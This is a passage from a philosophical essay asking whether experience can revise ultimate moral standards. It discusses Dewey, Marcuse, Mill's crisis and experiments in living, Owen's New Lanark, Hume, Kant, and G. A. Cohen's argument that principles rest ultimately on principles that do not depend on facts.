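Dewey tests a value judgment by whether acting on it solves the problem better than the other solutions people have imagined or tried. The result depends on how they described the problem. The manager's team thought it had a backlog, and a month of double shifts might well clear one. If the team had said instead that it had too few people for the work, the same month would not have solved the problem. Dewey allows people to revise such descriptions, but those who benefit from a description may see no reason to. *Human Nature and Conduct* adds to the difficulty by identifying the good with the meaning people find in an activity when it resolves a conflict among their impulses. A group might resolve its conflicts by turning on a minority, and find deep meaning in doing so.

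Herbert Marcuse, a German philosopher exiled in New York, pressed this objection in a review of *Theory of Valuation*. Dewey had distinguished unreasonable desires, which arise casually, from reasonable ones, which people form after considering their resources and the conditions that will decide the outcome. Marcuse replied that the desires behind fascism could be "frightfully reasonable" by this measure, because fascists had carefully weighed their resources and risks.

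Dewey had anticipated some of this. He argued that people should look at where their valuations came from. If they learned that a small group had promoted those valuations to protect its privileges, and had limited what everyone else could want or achieve, he thought they would surely revise them. Marcuse thought this too optimistic. Fascism satisfied desires common well beyond the ruling group, including desires for protection, power over a helpless enemy and relief from having to decide things for oneself. People with such desires could learn where their valuations came from and still not revise them. The regime's opponents could not show that their values worked until they had won. Marcuse concluded that Dewey was relying on a preference for freedom that he held before any test.

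The claim about the opponents goes too far. They could compare life under the regime with life before it and point to what the regime did to its victims. But a committed fascist would not accept the victims' suffering as evidence against his values, so Marcuse is right that Dewey needs a reason to count it.

Dewey relies here mainly on his view that moral evidence comes from several sources, which he presented to the French Philosophical Society in 1930 in the lecture "Three Independent Factors in Morals". Steven Fesmire, in *Ethics reconstructed*, considers the lecture a key to Dewey's ethics. The three factors are the good, which comes from what individuals want after reflection; the right, which comes from the claims people make on one another; and the virtuous, which comes from their approval and disapproval of each other's conduct and character. Dewey did not think that any of these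 could be reduced to the others, or that one always overrides the rest. He also thought that conflicts arise even within a single factor. A citizen whose country is fighting a war that her religion condemns has two conflicting duties, and she cannot decide which should prevail by working out which one is real.

More kinds of evidence can then count against a cruel solution. If the firm calls the double shifts a success because the orders went out, the manager's regret, the sick colleague's complaint and an outsider's disapproval all count against that judgment. Such evidence also helps the two managers who reacted differently to the same collapse. Each can ask what her colleague could reasonably have expected of her, and what people who knew the circumstances thought of her silence, instead of relying on her own guilt.

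However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Dewey could not take such evidence at face value. Some regrets come from old habits, some complaints are unreasonable and some disapproval is mere prejudice. People can test these reactions too, but they need some way to tell reasonable complaints from unreasonable ones, and a slave-owning society will dismiss the complaints that matter most. Dewey himself wrote that people in authority tend to think that what they want is right, and that even the best-intentioned of them are likely to be cut off from what others need. His remedy was to include everyone in the inquiry, which is why he valued democracy as a way of learning as well as a form of government. Later pragmatists have applied this idea to social movements.

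A powerful group might ask why it should include anyone else. Welchman reports two answers. Dewey thought that people are social from the start and learn most of their aims from others, so they nearly always give some weight to other people's interests. He also thought that a group which ignores outsiders tends to defeat itself by making enemies of people who could have helped it. The first answer is compatible with caring only about one's own tribe. The second works well when the outsiders can resist or have something to offer, but badly when they are few and weak. It also implies that exclusion is a mistake because it harms the group that excludes, even though most of the harm falls on the people left out.

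Dewey also relies on the appraisal of character. In *Human Nature and Conduct*, he asks utilitarians who count other people's pain as bad because they find it distressing why they shouldn't become callous, so that it no longer counts, or cruel, so that it counts as good. His own theory faces the same question, since a group could solve its problem by ceasing to mind what it does to others. He answers that what people become is one of the consequences they have to appraise. Someone who laughs at the victims of an earthquake may not add to their suffering, but he strengthens a disposition that leads to cruelty, and others can condemn the laugh for that reason. On this view, people should ask whether they could approve of someone who had a desire before they endorse it.

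Dewey recommends comparing earlier judgments with what happened, and working out how much of the difference was due to one's own character. The manager can apply this by asking whether nobody could have foreseen the collapse, or whether she missed it because she disliked confrontation and preferred not to think about the hours. Dewey's example is a man so absorbed in carrying out a scheme that the pain it causes others hardly occurs to him.

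Dewey concludes that people should cultivate sensitivity, generosity, imagination and impartiality, because these habits help them see what their actions are likely to lead to. This gives a careless manager a good reason to change, since she is missing facts that bear on things she already cares about. It gives much less reason to a torturer, who may be extremely sensitive to other people's pain and use what he notices to make it worse. Dewey would say that the good is what people with foresight and wide sympathies desire, but the torturer can have plenty of foresight, and no consequence he has overlooked explains why he should acquire the sympathies.

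## Mill and experiments in living

John Stuart Mill (1806–1873) had a more direct answer to the torturer. Torture causes misery, and Mill judged actions by their effects on the happiness of everyone concerned, whatever the person acting cared about. He took this principle of utility from his father, James Mill, and from the English reformer Jeremy Bentham. In *Utilitarianism*, Mill treats it as the ultimate standard of morality, and other moral rules as secondary principles that people have learned from experience.

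### What mankind has already learned

Critics complained that nobody has time to work out how an act will affect the general happiness before doing it. Mill replied that people have had the whole past of the human species to work this out. A man tempted to steal or kill does not have to start wondering whether theft and murder make people unhappy, just as a sailor does not have to calculate the positions of the stars, because his almanac already lists them. Mill thought philosophers could already improve on many of the inherited rules, and that people still had much to learn about the effects of their actions.

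His discussion of lying shows how the two levels fit together. Every lie weakens trust a little, and much happiness depends on trust, so a lie told to escape an awkward moment usually does more harm than good. But Mill allows exceptions, such as keeping information from a criminal or bad news from someone dangerously ill, and he uses the principle of utility to set their limits. He thinks people need to appeal to that principle only when secondary principles conflict. The manager faced such a conflict between her rule against overruling her staff and her concern for their health. Mill would tell her to ask which course would have done more for the happiness of everyone affected, and to adjust her rule accordingly.

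An instrumentalist could accept all of this, and Millgram (2000), in *Mill's Proof of the Principle of Utility*, reads Mill as an instrumentalist. Mill held that people can prove something good only by showing that it is a means to something they already accept as good without proof. The only evidence that the things they accept without proof are desirable is that people desire them. On this view, experience can correct any rule about how to promote happiness, but it is hard to see how it could correct the principle that happiness is what matters. Mill did, however, want experience to settle what happiness consists of.

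### Competent judges

According to *Poetry, Pushpin and the Non-Instrumental Valuing of Nature*, Bentham recognised no differences in quality between pleasures, so pushpin, a children's game, could be as good as poetry. Mill disagreed and proposed a test. If all or almost all the people who have experienced two pleasures clearly prefer one, and not because they feel morally obliged to, then that one is more desirable. If they would not give it up for any amount of the other, even though it brings more discontent, it is also of higher quality. When people who have experienced both disagree, the majority decides.

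Mill was confident that people who knew both kinds of life would prefer one that used their intellect, imagination and moral feelings, and that few would agree to become an animal in return for all of an animal's pleasures. He saw no alternative to a vote among people with experience of both, since only someone who has felt two pains can say which is worse.

Few people have fully tried both of the lives Mill compares. Mill says that Socrates knows both sides of the question, while the fool knows only his own. But Socrates has tried only the fool's pleasures, such as good dinners, and has never lived as someone satisfied by them alone. Mill needs judges who have tried both lives, because he uses their preferences to rank whole "modes of existence". His evidence is also mostly about what people would refuse to become, which shows what they think of a life more than what it is like to live it.

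Mill attributes this refusal chiefly to a sense of dignity, but interpreters disagree about what that sense is. Fox, in *Two Pessimisms in Mill*, notes that some treat it as a further pleasure, while others think it includes a judgment of value that is not about pleasure. If the second group is right, the judges may be reporting that a life is nobler rather than more enjoyable.

Trying one way of life may also leave a person unable to enjoy the other. Mill considers people who start out with youthful enthusiasm for everything noble and sink into laziness and selfishness. They have tried both the higher and the lower pleasures, and they seem to prefer the lower. He answers that they had already lost the capacity for the higher pleasures before they chose the lower. He calls this capacity "a very tender plant" and says it soon dies in most young people if their work and company don't exercise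 it.

Mill may often be right that people who give up a higher pleasure have lost the capacity for it. A woman who played the violin at twenty and now spends every evening watching television may no longer be able to follow a string quartet, in which case she is not comparing the two pleasures. But if Mill treated her preference as proof that she had lost the capacity, no judge's preference could ever count against his view. He needs separate evidence, such as whether she can still hear what the players are doing. Training can also leave a violinist unable to enjoy a singalong in a pub. Mill wants judges who are equally susceptible to both pleasures, and there may be very few of them, especially when one of the lives involves what philosophers now call a transformative experience.

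### The argument of *On Liberty*

If the best evidence about a way of life comes from people who have lived it, someone has to try it before others can learn from it. In *On Liberty*, Mill argues that because people are fallible, they need different "experiments of living" as much as they need different opinions.

Mill called custom presumptive evidence of what earlier generations had learned, and he did not think people should ignore it. But he argued that those generations may have had too little experience, or misread it. Even if they were right about themselves, their customs may not suit someone with an unusual character or circumstances. And a person who follows even a good and suitable custom only because it is the custom gets no practice in judging or choosing.

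Customs can also have false negatives, which nobody will find while everyone follows the customs, just as the manager found hers only by breaking her rule. Mill thought that only a few people would find anything better than established practice, but that everyone else depended on those few to improve. He confined the experiments to conduct that does not injure others, a limit now known as the harm principle.

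Mill's point about unusual characters makes the results of these experiments harder to use. He compares choosing a life to buying boots, which fit only if a bootmaker measures the customer or the customer has a whole warehouse to choose from. If people differ that much, a successful experiment may show only what suits the person who tried it. Others still learn that the option exists, and people who resemble her learn more. But Mill hopes that experiments will reveal customs fit for general adoption, as well as help each person find her own way of life. The more people differ, the less he can expect experiments to reveal such customs.

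*On Liberty* also gives little guidance on how to tell whether an experiment has succeeded. Mill counts individuality as part of well-being, so he would think a life had gone well partly because someone had chosen it for herself. The Calvinists he describes would see the same life as sinful self-will, because they think people need only surrender to the will of God. Mill admits that his greatest difficulty is people's indifference to individuality, not disagreement about how to achieve it. He can only suggest to people who do not want liberty that they might learn something from those who do.

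### Mill's breakdown as a test of Bentham

The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (1991), in *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living*, finds a fuller account of success and failure in Mill's own life. She treats his upbringing as a test of Bentham's conception of the good. As Schliesser (2024) summarizes it in *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living*, James Mill performed the experiment on his son, who could refute the conception because he had a crisis for which Bentham's theories gave him no remedy.

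Mill writes in his *Autobiography* that his father believed people love or hate things because experience has linked those things with pleasure or pain. So he thought a good education should link pleasure as firmly as possible with whatever benefits mankind, and Mill's teachers relied on praise, blame, reward and punishment to do this. Mill first read Bentham at fifteen, and from then on he wanted to reform the world and expected this to make him happy.

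In the autumn of 1826, when Mill was twenty and in low spirits, he asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he hoped for came about at once, and realised that he would not. He went on working from habit, but for months he enjoyed almost nothing, and he doubted that he could bear to live like that for more than a year.

Mill blamed the habit of analysis, which separates ideas that people have joined only by chance. Analysis can strengthen the link between a cause and its effect, because that link exists in nature. But if only praise and blame have taught a boy to associate pleasure with the good of mankind, analysis weakens the association. Mill had learned to analyse before his feelings were strong enough to survive it, and he was left with "a well-equipped ship and a rudder, but no sail". He still believed that caring about other people was the surest source of happiness,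 but this belief did not make him care.

After some months Mill came across a passage in the memoirs of the French writer Jean-François Marmontel, who as a boy had lost his father and promised his family that he would be everything to them. Mill wept, and was relieved that he could still feel something. In the autumn of 1828 he read Wordsworth, whose poems describe what people feel and think around natural beauty. The poems gave him a pleasure that everyone could share and that did not depend on having evils to fight. His habit of analysis did not destroy this pleasure. He later tried to persuade a friend, the reformer John Roebuck, that a person can feel the beauty of a sunlit cloud intensely while knowing that it is water vapour.

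*Poetry, Pushpin and the Non-Instrumental Valuing of Nature* explains that, for Bentham, no object deserves to give pleasure more than any other, except so far as enjoying it leads to further pleasure. A follower of Bentham could have advised Mill to form new associations, but could not have told him why anything was worth the effort once he had stopped caring about pleasure in general. Anderson's diagnosis, as Fox summarises it, is that merely subjective pleasures dissolve when people reason about them. On this reading, Wordsworth helped because Mill could see the mountains and the lives of ordinary people as worth caring about, not just as things he had learned to enjoy.

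Schliesser quotes the general criterion that Anderson draws from Mill's case. A conception of the good must give someone a "personally compelling" way of understanding herself, meaning that she can accept the reasons it gives her. It must also explain and resolve her predicament, including "the reasons for crisis and for recovery from it". In Anderson's view, Bentham's conception failed this test when Mill tried to live by it, and the conception Mill developed afterwards, which makes the cultivation of feeling part of a good life, did better.

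The criterion could help the manager. Suppose she still thinks that good management means deferring to her staff, but she despairs over the colleague who collapsed. Her standard implies that she managed well and has nothing to regret. If she cannot believe this, and can make sense of her despair only by supposing that she was responsible for her colleague's health, she has some reason to prefer a standard that includes that responsibility. Mill's case has a further advantage, because he could recognise the failure without a new standard, since months of misery are bad by Bentham's standard too.

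Bentham's side may be able to explain the crisis. Mill's own explanation relies on the theory of his father, James Mill, that feelings come from association. A follower of Bentham could accept that explanation and conclude that James Mill picked the right goal but taught it badly. Anderson's case is therefore stronger on the remedy than on the explanation.

### Weighing one man's evidence

As an experiment, Mill's upbringing had one subject and several treatments. He absorbed Bentham's conception of the good, but he also learned very early to analyse everything. He thought the oddities of his education had given his crisis its special character. Roebuck is a rough comparison. He shared Mill's politics and loved poetry, music and painting, but he saw no value in cultivating the feelings, and by Mill's account he had not undergone a similar change. Bentham's doctrine may therefore have done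 harm only when combined with Mill's schooling.

Mill's crisis also has many rival explanations. *Poetry, Pushpin and the Non-Instrumental Valuing of Nature* mentions a suggestion that an underlying condition turned Mill against Bentham's ideas, and that he supplied the theory later. Fox lists several philosophical alternatives to Anderson's diagnosis. Kieran Setiya traces the crisis to a life devoted to negative ends, since making life less bad cannot make it good. Colin Heydt attributes it to finite objects, whose pleasures run out too soon. Mill's recollections support both explanations. He worried that once reformers had removed every hardship, life would have nothing left to enjoy, and he was tormented by the thought that composers would one day run out of tunes. If Setiya is right, Mill could have kept Bentham's conception of the good and looked for positive pleasures.

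Mill's recovery does not settle the matter, because it began when he read Marmontel, more than a year before he read Wordsworth. Depression often lifts without any change of philosophy, and Mill had relapses lasting months. He had read all of Byron at his lowest point and felt worse. Wordsworth may have suited him better, or he may have been well enough by then to enjoy poetry.

Mill also wrote the only full report. Austin, in *John Stuart Mill, the Autobiography, and the Paradox of Happiness*, calls the *Autobiography* "notoriously guarded" and notes that Mill cut emotional language about his father from a draft of 1853–54. These cuts matter because a difficult relationship with his father, who designed the experiment, is an obvious rival explanation for the crisis. *Poetry, Pushpin and the Non-Instrumental Valuing of Nature* defends taking Mill's account seriously, partly because people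 too readily overrule what sufferers from mental illness say about themselves. That is a good reason to listen to Mill about what the crisis was like, but he had no special access to what caused it.

Anderson's criterion does not solve this problem, because a mistaken explanation can also be compelling. The Victorian Web notes that Mill's story closely resembles Evangelical accounts of religious conversion, and Mill himself compares his low mood to that of Methodists first convinced of their sin. A convert could explain her despair by sin and her recovery by grace, find the explanation compelling, and never despair again. She would seem to pass the test as well as Mill did. Anderson could reply that an explanation has to be true to count, but then the relief that Mill and the convert felt is only part of the evidence, and we also need to know what caused each recovery.

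The crisis is still some evidence against Bentham's conception, at least for people like Mill, and others can check Mill's diagnosis against their own lives. It will be much more plausible if people who regard their pleasures as arbitrary tend to lose them, while people who think the objects of their pleasures are worth enjoying tend to keep them. Mill himself was less cautious, and recommended part of his new theory of life to the great majority of mankind, namely that people find happiness only by aiming at something else.

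### Experiments by groups

Experiments involving many people avoid some of these problems. Muldoon (2015), in *Expanding the Justificatory Framework of Mill's Experiments in Living*, extends Mill's idea from the good (what makes a life worth living) to the right (the terms on which people live together). Mill's crisis could teach him little about the right, since one person alone can't test a way of sharing power or dividing work. In her later work on the abolition of slavery, Anderson studied moral learning by whole societies.

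Muldoon contrasts his approach with public reason, the view that political arrangements are justified by reasons that citizens share. He thinks a political culture is justified by people's ability to reject the consensus and try alternatives. In passages that Schliesser quotes, Muldoon argues that diverse groups discover new reasons as they work out how to live with one another, and that this process never ends. People can also learn from it why an existing arrangement works. The manager's firm, for instance, might let the staff at one branch decide everything by vote while managers at another keep a veto. After a few years, employees who had worked at both could report problems that nobody foresaw when the firm drew up the rules.

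Such a comparison has many subjects, and people who did not design it can describe the results. But it still needs a way to recognise success. An arrangement may last because it treats people well, or because they cannot afford to leave. Schliesser therefore reads Muldoon as saying that how a group survives matters as well as whether it survives.

Robert Owen (1771–1858), a self-made industrialist who later became a famous socialist, claimed to have confirmed his principles on a large scale at New Lanark, a Scottish mill village. He housed and educated his workers there and postponed children's employment so that they could go to school. He wanted the population to be more productive, orderly and generous, and less criminal. In *A New View of Society* (1813–16), he described the village, which was very profitable, as an experiment. His main principle was that people can achieve their own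 happiness only by promoting the community's. He said that more than twenty years of experience had proved his views, and that his principles applied to "all times, persons, and circumstances".

The profits are good evidence that healthier and better educated workers produced more, but much weaker evidence for Owen's principles about happiness and conduct. Schliesser points out that Owen published no protocols or data, and that the villagers' children learned his principles from a very early age. Their agreement would therefore have been partly a product of the experiment, as the young Mill's enthusiasm for Bentham was. Owen also chose the measures of success, order and productivity, which an employer would want whether or not his workers' lives were going well. He said he had adapted his plans to the "present irrational systems" around him, so he could have credited any success to his principles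 and blamed any failure on the surroundings.

Owen's principles were close to Bentham's, so if both reports are right, New Lanark supported much the same outlook that Mill's crisis had counted against. But the two experiments measured different things. Mill asked whether he could still care about his life, while Owen could measure his success without asking his workers that question. Owen then proposed to apply his principles to the whole nation from above, and Schliesser suggests reading *On Liberty* partly as an attack on this kind of reform. He also thinks Owen must have come to see some merit in similar objections, since Owen spent much of his later life on small communities organised from below, such as New Harmony.

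### Did Mill change his ultimate standard?

Mill says that throughout his crisis he "never, indeed, wavered" in his belief that happiness is the test of conduct and the end of life. By his own account, he changed his view of how people become happy. They have to care about something other than their own happiness, such as other people or an art, and they have to cultivate their feelings as well as their intellect. Both lessons are secondary principles. The young Mill would have agreed that misery counts against a way of life, so he could learn them without giving up anything fundamental.

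The doctrine of higher pleasures is a bigger change. Before 1826 Mill would presumably have denied that one pleasure could be better than any amount of another. But the crisis does not clearly support this doctrine. Mill observes that earlier utilitarians had preferred mental pleasures because they last longer, cost less and are safer. A follower of Bentham could explain the value of Wordsworth's poems in the same way, since they gave Mill much lasting pleasure for the price of two volumes. To conclude that the pleasure was also of a higher kind, Mill needed the verdict of the competent judges. If those judges are really responding to dignity, Mill had added a second standard while still calling it happiness.

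His claim that he never wavered is also less informative than it seems. Millgram argues that Mill uses "happiness" for whatever people desire for its own sake, so "everyone desires happiness" only means that people desire what they desire. If so, Mill could have come out of the crisis caring only about mountains and still said that happiness was his end. Millgram adds that Mill's diagnosis amounts to an argument that an instrumentalist ought to find life unlivable, though Mill officially remained an instrumentalist until he died.

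The principle of utility also requires people to count everyone's happiness equally, and Mill's crisis did not test that requirement. He learned what he needed to enjoy his own life. A torturer who cared only about himself could have gone through the same breakdown, read the same poems and recovered without gaining any reason to care about his victims.

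## The view that experience teaches only means and applications

Philosophers who think that experience cannot correct an ultimate standard would not expect the torturer's breakdown to give him a better one. He could learn from it what makes him miserable and what cheers him up, but these are lessons about means. David Hume (1711–1776) and Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) both held a version of this view but disagreed about where ultimate standards come from. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen (1941–2009) later gave an argument that depends on neither of their theories.

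### Hume: ends come from desire

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argued that reason discovers what is true, and that no truth moves people to act unless it bears on something they want or want to avoid. He called reason "the slave of the passions". People can call a passion unreasonable if it rests on a false belief, as when a child fears a monster under the bed, or if it leads them to choose means that will not work, but in both cases the mistake is in the belief. Hume still thought cruelty was a vice, because people who consider it impartially disapprove of it. But a torturer who doesn't share their disapproval has a defect of feeling and need not be wrong about any fact.

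Hume argues briefly in his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751) that our reasons for wanting things eventually end. Ask a man why he exercises, and he will say that he wants to stay healthy. Ask why he wants that, and he will say that illness is painful. If you then ask why he hates pain, he can give no further reason. Experience could still teach him a lot about exercise, such as that running is ruining his knees. You might object that experience also taught him that pain is bad, because he has felt it. Hume would answer that feeling pain makes people hate it but does not show them a further fact about its badness.

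Later followers of Hume often add an argument that uses an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man has butter on his list but margarine in his basket, he should change what is in the basket. If the detective has written down butter when the man bought margarine, the detective should change the list. Beliefs are like the detective's list, because they are supposed to match the world. Desires are like the shopper's list, so a mismatch with the world does not show that a desire is mistaken. If the manager wants her staff to make their own decisions and finds that they don't, she has a reason to change the office but no reason yet to change what she wants.

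This explains why an unsatisfied desire is not an error, but a desire might still be an error even if it is satisfied. The shopper could bring the butter home, taste it and decide that he was wrong to want it. Followers of Hume have to say either that he wanted something else all along, such as a pleasant breakfast, or that tasting the butter changed his desires.

Defenders of this view can point out that experience often changes desires without correcting a mistake. A man who has never cared about babies holds his newborn daughter and would now give up almost anything for her. He has a new final end, but he was not wrong before, and a neighbour who remains indifferent to babies is not overlooking anything. Love, illness, habit and advertising all produce new ends, and we can explain this without supposing that people perceive what is worth wanting. Their view also explains why well-informed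 people can still want different things.

This view's main difficulty is that people sometimes reject a new desire when they learn what caused it, as Michelle might if a medicine had produced her pleasure in the trees. A follower of Hume can reply that she also has desires about her desires, and does not want a pill to choose her career. This reply is plausible for Michelle but less satisfying for a man who stops bullying and says he finally saw what he was doing. If he had always had some sympathy for other people but had avoided noticing their distress, Hume can say that the man learned a fact and his sympathy then led him to stop. If he had no such sympathy, he has changed for the better by our standards, but on Hume's view he has not discovered anything.

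### Kant: examples need a principle

Kant thought the torturer was irrational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy*, he held that all moral requirements depend on one principle, the categorical imperative, which people must follow whatever they desire. The best-known version of the principle requires people to act only on policies they could will everyone to follow. Kant took this principle to be a standard of rationality. Thomas Hobbes had also connected morality with reason, but his rational principles were about how people could satisfy their desires.

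Experience, however, could not reveal the torturer's error to him. In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant wanted a moral philosophy "carefully cleansed of everything empirical". He argued that a moral law must hold for every rational being, whereas experience only shows how people and their circumstances happen to be. Even if nobody had ever been a completely sincere friend, people would still have a duty to be sincere with their friends.

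Kant also denied that anyone could derive morality from examples. Before people can use an example as a model, they have to judge by some principle whether it deserves to be one. He thought people have to compare even Jesus with their idea of moral perfection before they can recognise him as good. The manager might similarly admire a former boss who never interfered with her staff. The boss may have respected their judgment or just been lazy, and the manager cannot learn good management from the example unless she already has some idea of the difference.

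Kant says that people still need experience to sharpen their judgment, partly so that they can tell which cases a moral law covers and partly to give the law some influence over what they do. A newly qualified doctor may be certain that she must not deceive her patients, but not realise that when she says "we'll just run a few tests", most of them take her to mean that nothing is wrong. Unless she learns from her patients which words deceive them, she will break her principle without noticing. Examples also encourage people by showing that they can do what morality requires. In his later *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant included principles of application that draw on the particular nature of human beings.

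Kant's point about examples is weaker than it looks. Most people who hear about the doctor who cuts up one healthy patient to save five reject his plan at once, and many could not name the principle he breaks. They seem more certain that the plan is wrong than they are of any principle. Kant answers that ordinary people use the right principle all the time without being able to state it. That may be true, but then their verdicts on examples are at least evidence about which principle they are using, so a person who had stated her principle wrongly could discover the mistake by considering a case.

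### Cohen's argument from promises

Cohen, who taught at Oxford, published "Facts and Principles" in 2003 and included a longer version in *Rescuing Justice and Equality* (2008). He was arguing against the American philosopher John Rawls, who held that even the first principles of justice depend on facts about human life. Cohen thought that some principles depend on facts, but only because of other principles that don't. He used "principle" to mean a general directive about what people ought or ought not to do, and "fact" to mean any truth, other than a principle, that someone might reasonably think supports a principle.

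Cohen's main example is a woman who believes that people should keep their promises. Her reason is that people can successfully pursue their projects only if others keep promises to them. Cohen asks why this fact is a reason to keep promises. She will presumably say that we should help people to pursue their projects. If she did not believe that, the fact would give her no reason to keep a promise. And she could still believe that we should help people to pursue their projects even if she found out that promises make no difference to anyone's projects.

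She may also have a reason for helping people with their projects. Next, as *Facts, principles, and global justice* (Go, 2023) describes, she appeals to the principle that, other things being equal, we should promote people's happiness. If she would hold that principle whatever the facts were, her chain of reasons ends there.

The general argument has three premises, which Bertram (2003), in *Cohen on facts and principles*, sets out:

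1. Whenever a fact supports a principle, there is an explanation of why it does.
2. That explanation includes or implies a more ultimate principle, which the person would still accept if she stopped believing the fact.
3. The series of explanations does not go on forever.

Cohen concludes that anyone who bases a principle on facts, and who is clear about what she believes and why, also holds a principle that rests on no facts.

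Cohen thought it self-evident that when a fact supports a principle, there is always an explanation of why it does. This reminded some readers of Lewis Carroll's tortoise, who refuses to accept any inference until Achilles adds its rule as a premise, and then demands another rule for the longer inference. Cohen replied that he was asking why a fact counts as a reason, not adding premises to make an argument valid, and that he could stop asking once he reached a principle that doesn't depend on any fact.

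Cohen challenged his critics to find a case where the explanation doesn't include a more ultimate principle, but he did not try to prove that it always must. According to *Rescuing the Fact-Insensitivity Thesis* (da Costa, 2024), Cohen considered one candidate himself, Rawls's original position, in which people choose principles of justice knowing general facts about human beings but not their own place in society. The instruction to adopt whatever they choose is a method for selecting principles, so it might connect the facts to a principle of justice without any further principle about how to act. Cohen answered that the choosers would pick a principle because of a fact only if they would also pick a more ultimate one without knowing the fact.

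To support his claim that the series ends, Cohen challenged anyone to continue one past about five principles. He also doubted that there are infinitely many relevant principles, and he thought that a person who could never finish giving her reasons would not know why she held her principles. Ypi (2012) objects that the argument faces the same difficulty as Plato's theory of Forms. If large things need a Form of largeness to explain what they share, the things and the Form together may need another Form, and so on. Perhaps the woman likewise needs a further principle to explain how her fact and her principle about projects jointly support keeping promises. Cohen could reply that nothing is left to explain, because once she accepts that we should help people with their projects and that keeping promises does this, she can see why promises matter.

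The manager's first year seems to fit Cohen's account. If he asked her why the collapse shows that managers should stop dangerous plans, she would probably say that managers should protect their staff's health. She could believe this even if nobody had ever fallen ill at work.

### What grounds a principle and what reveals it

Cohen's conclusion would rule out learning an ultimate standard from experience only if people had to discover principles in the order in which the principles explain one another. Bertram notes that Cohen did not mean to describe how people acquire their principles, and that Cohen accepted this would involve engaging with facts.

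The philosopher Thomas Hurka illustrates the difference in a comment on Mandle (2009), in *Cohen on Rescuing Justice from the Facts (ch.6)*. The law of gravity explains why a ball falls, but people discovered the law by watching things fall. An ultimate moral principle could similarly explain why particular acts are wrong, while people's judgments about those acts are their evidence for the principle. Robert Jubb, whose 2009 critique da Costa discusses, adds that the woman may believe in the principle of helping people with their projects only because it explains why she should keep promises. If something she learned made her lose confidence in promises, she could lose confidence in the more ultimate principle too.

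Mandle doubts that this distinction works in ethics. We can explain why a ball falls without justifying its fall, but he thinks that explaining why a principle is true just means giving reasons to accept it. An ultimate principle can't be based on a further principle, or it would not be ultimate, and Cohen says it can't be based on a fact either. Mandle concludes that it must either justify itself or have no justification. Bertram replies in the same discussion that someone could reasonably believe a principle because a reliable expert told her it was true. Mandle answers that the expert's own reasons are then what justify the belief.

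Hurka and Bertram have the stronger argument. If the expert is reliable, her testimony supports believing the principle, and her reliability explains why, rather than some more ultimate directive about how to act. Cohen's claim that only a further principle can explain the support is therefore false for evidence of this kind. The manager's distress could support even an ultimate standard in the same way if distress is a reliable sign of what is bad, but Cohen's argument gives no reason to think that it is or isn't.

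Cohen allowed less than this. Mandle points to a footnote in which Cohen accepts a version of reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting principles and judgments about cases until they fit, but refuses to include factual beliefs in the process. Cohen could say that the manager needs only the conditional judgment that a manager should oppose a plan if it would exhaust someone to the point of collapse. She could have reached that judgment by reading a novel, so it does not matter whether anyone actually collapsed.

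That seems right in principle, but she had the chance to imagine an exhausted colleague before the double shifts began, and she kept quiet. Perhaps she could judge the case properly only after watching someone spend six months recovering. A person with a perfect imagination would not have needed to see it, but Mill recommended experiments in living to people whose imaginations were limited.

### Critics of the premises

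Kofman (2012), in *How Insensitive*, accepts that facts sometimes support principles through more general principles, but denies that they always do. In other cases, he thinks, people justify a principle by showing what is valuable about it, given the facts. Cohen's defenders could try to make a principle independent of a fact by writing the fact into it as a condition, as in "if people can pursue their projects only when others keep promises, keep promises". Kofman objects that this is trivial and explains nothing. His alternative resembles Millgram's view that people can judge an experience to be desirable without inferring this from a standard. It needs the same defence, since Cohen will ask why these facts reveal something valuable and others do not.

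David Miller, Cohen's colleague at Oxford, argued that facts can ground principles in two further ways. One, Go reports, is by making a principle likely to be true. For example, a small bird in an English garden with an orange breast and a white wing-bar is very probably a chaffinch, though its markings don't guarantee it. Go replies that here facts support another fact, and that Miller doesn't show how this would work for principles. That is a fair objection to the chaffinch example, but the reliable expert is a better example. Go also objects that such evidence would not make the principle itself depend on facts. This is true, but people can still learn a principle from evidence it doesn't depend on.

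The other way is by presupposition. Miller argued that liberty could not be important in itself unless human beings could consciously make choices. Cohen answered that a presupposition is not a reason. "The King of France is bald" presupposes that there is a King of France, but so does "The King of France is not bald", and nothing can be a reason for a claim if it equally supports the opposite. Likewise, respecting people's choices and thwarting them both presuppose that people can choose.

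Go adds that somebody has to decide which facts matter. Miller thinks states may control their borders because they need that control to meet their duties of justice to their own citizens. Joseph Carens thinks borders should generally be open because people's prospects would then be much more equal. Both factual claims could be true, and no further fact settles which is more important. Go concludes that the choice requires a more fundamental principle. It does require something besides facts, but that could be a judgment about the particular case, like the one Dewey's suit buyer made in the shop when he had to set the weights for himself.

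The deeper disagreement is about what principles are for. In *Justice for Earthlings*, Miller describes justice as a human invention shaped by the circumstances of human life. He thinks that if those circumstances changed radically, justice would disappear in any form we could recognise. He wants principles that can guide fellow citizens who already have beliefs about justice, and thinks different principles suit families, firms and states. Thomas Pogge similarly asks why a morality should have to cover every possible world. Cohen admitted that it is bewildering to say what principles we would affirm for adults who were like us but normally lived for only twenty-four hours. Mandle takes this as a sign that our most secure moral judgments are about people like ourselves, and that we should begin with those judgments.

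This suggests that Cohen's result is less useful than it sounds, but it does not refute Cohen, who said that political philosophy is about what we should think, even when that makes no practical difference. Rossi (2015), in *Facts, Principles, and (Real) Politics*, accepts that some principles are independent of facts but denies that they can settle particular political judgments. Lippert-Rasmussen defends the practical importance of such principles. According to Go, Lippert-Rasmussen points out that people oppose torture and the death penalty on grounds that do not depend on facts, and that this opposition still guides what they do.

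Later defenders are also cautious about what they have established. Johannsen, in *On the Theoretical Significance of G.A. Cohen's Fact-Insensitivity Thesis*, notes that Cohen wrote little about how to justify a principle that rests on no facts. da Costa argues that all the published objections fail, but adds that Cohen's thesis could still be false. He defends it partly with the theory that explaining things means unifying them under a few patterns. If ultimate principles explain other principles in this way, experience could still bear on the ultimate ones indirectly, because a principle that fitted few of the judgments a person has kept would not unify much.

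### How much can change below the ultimate standard

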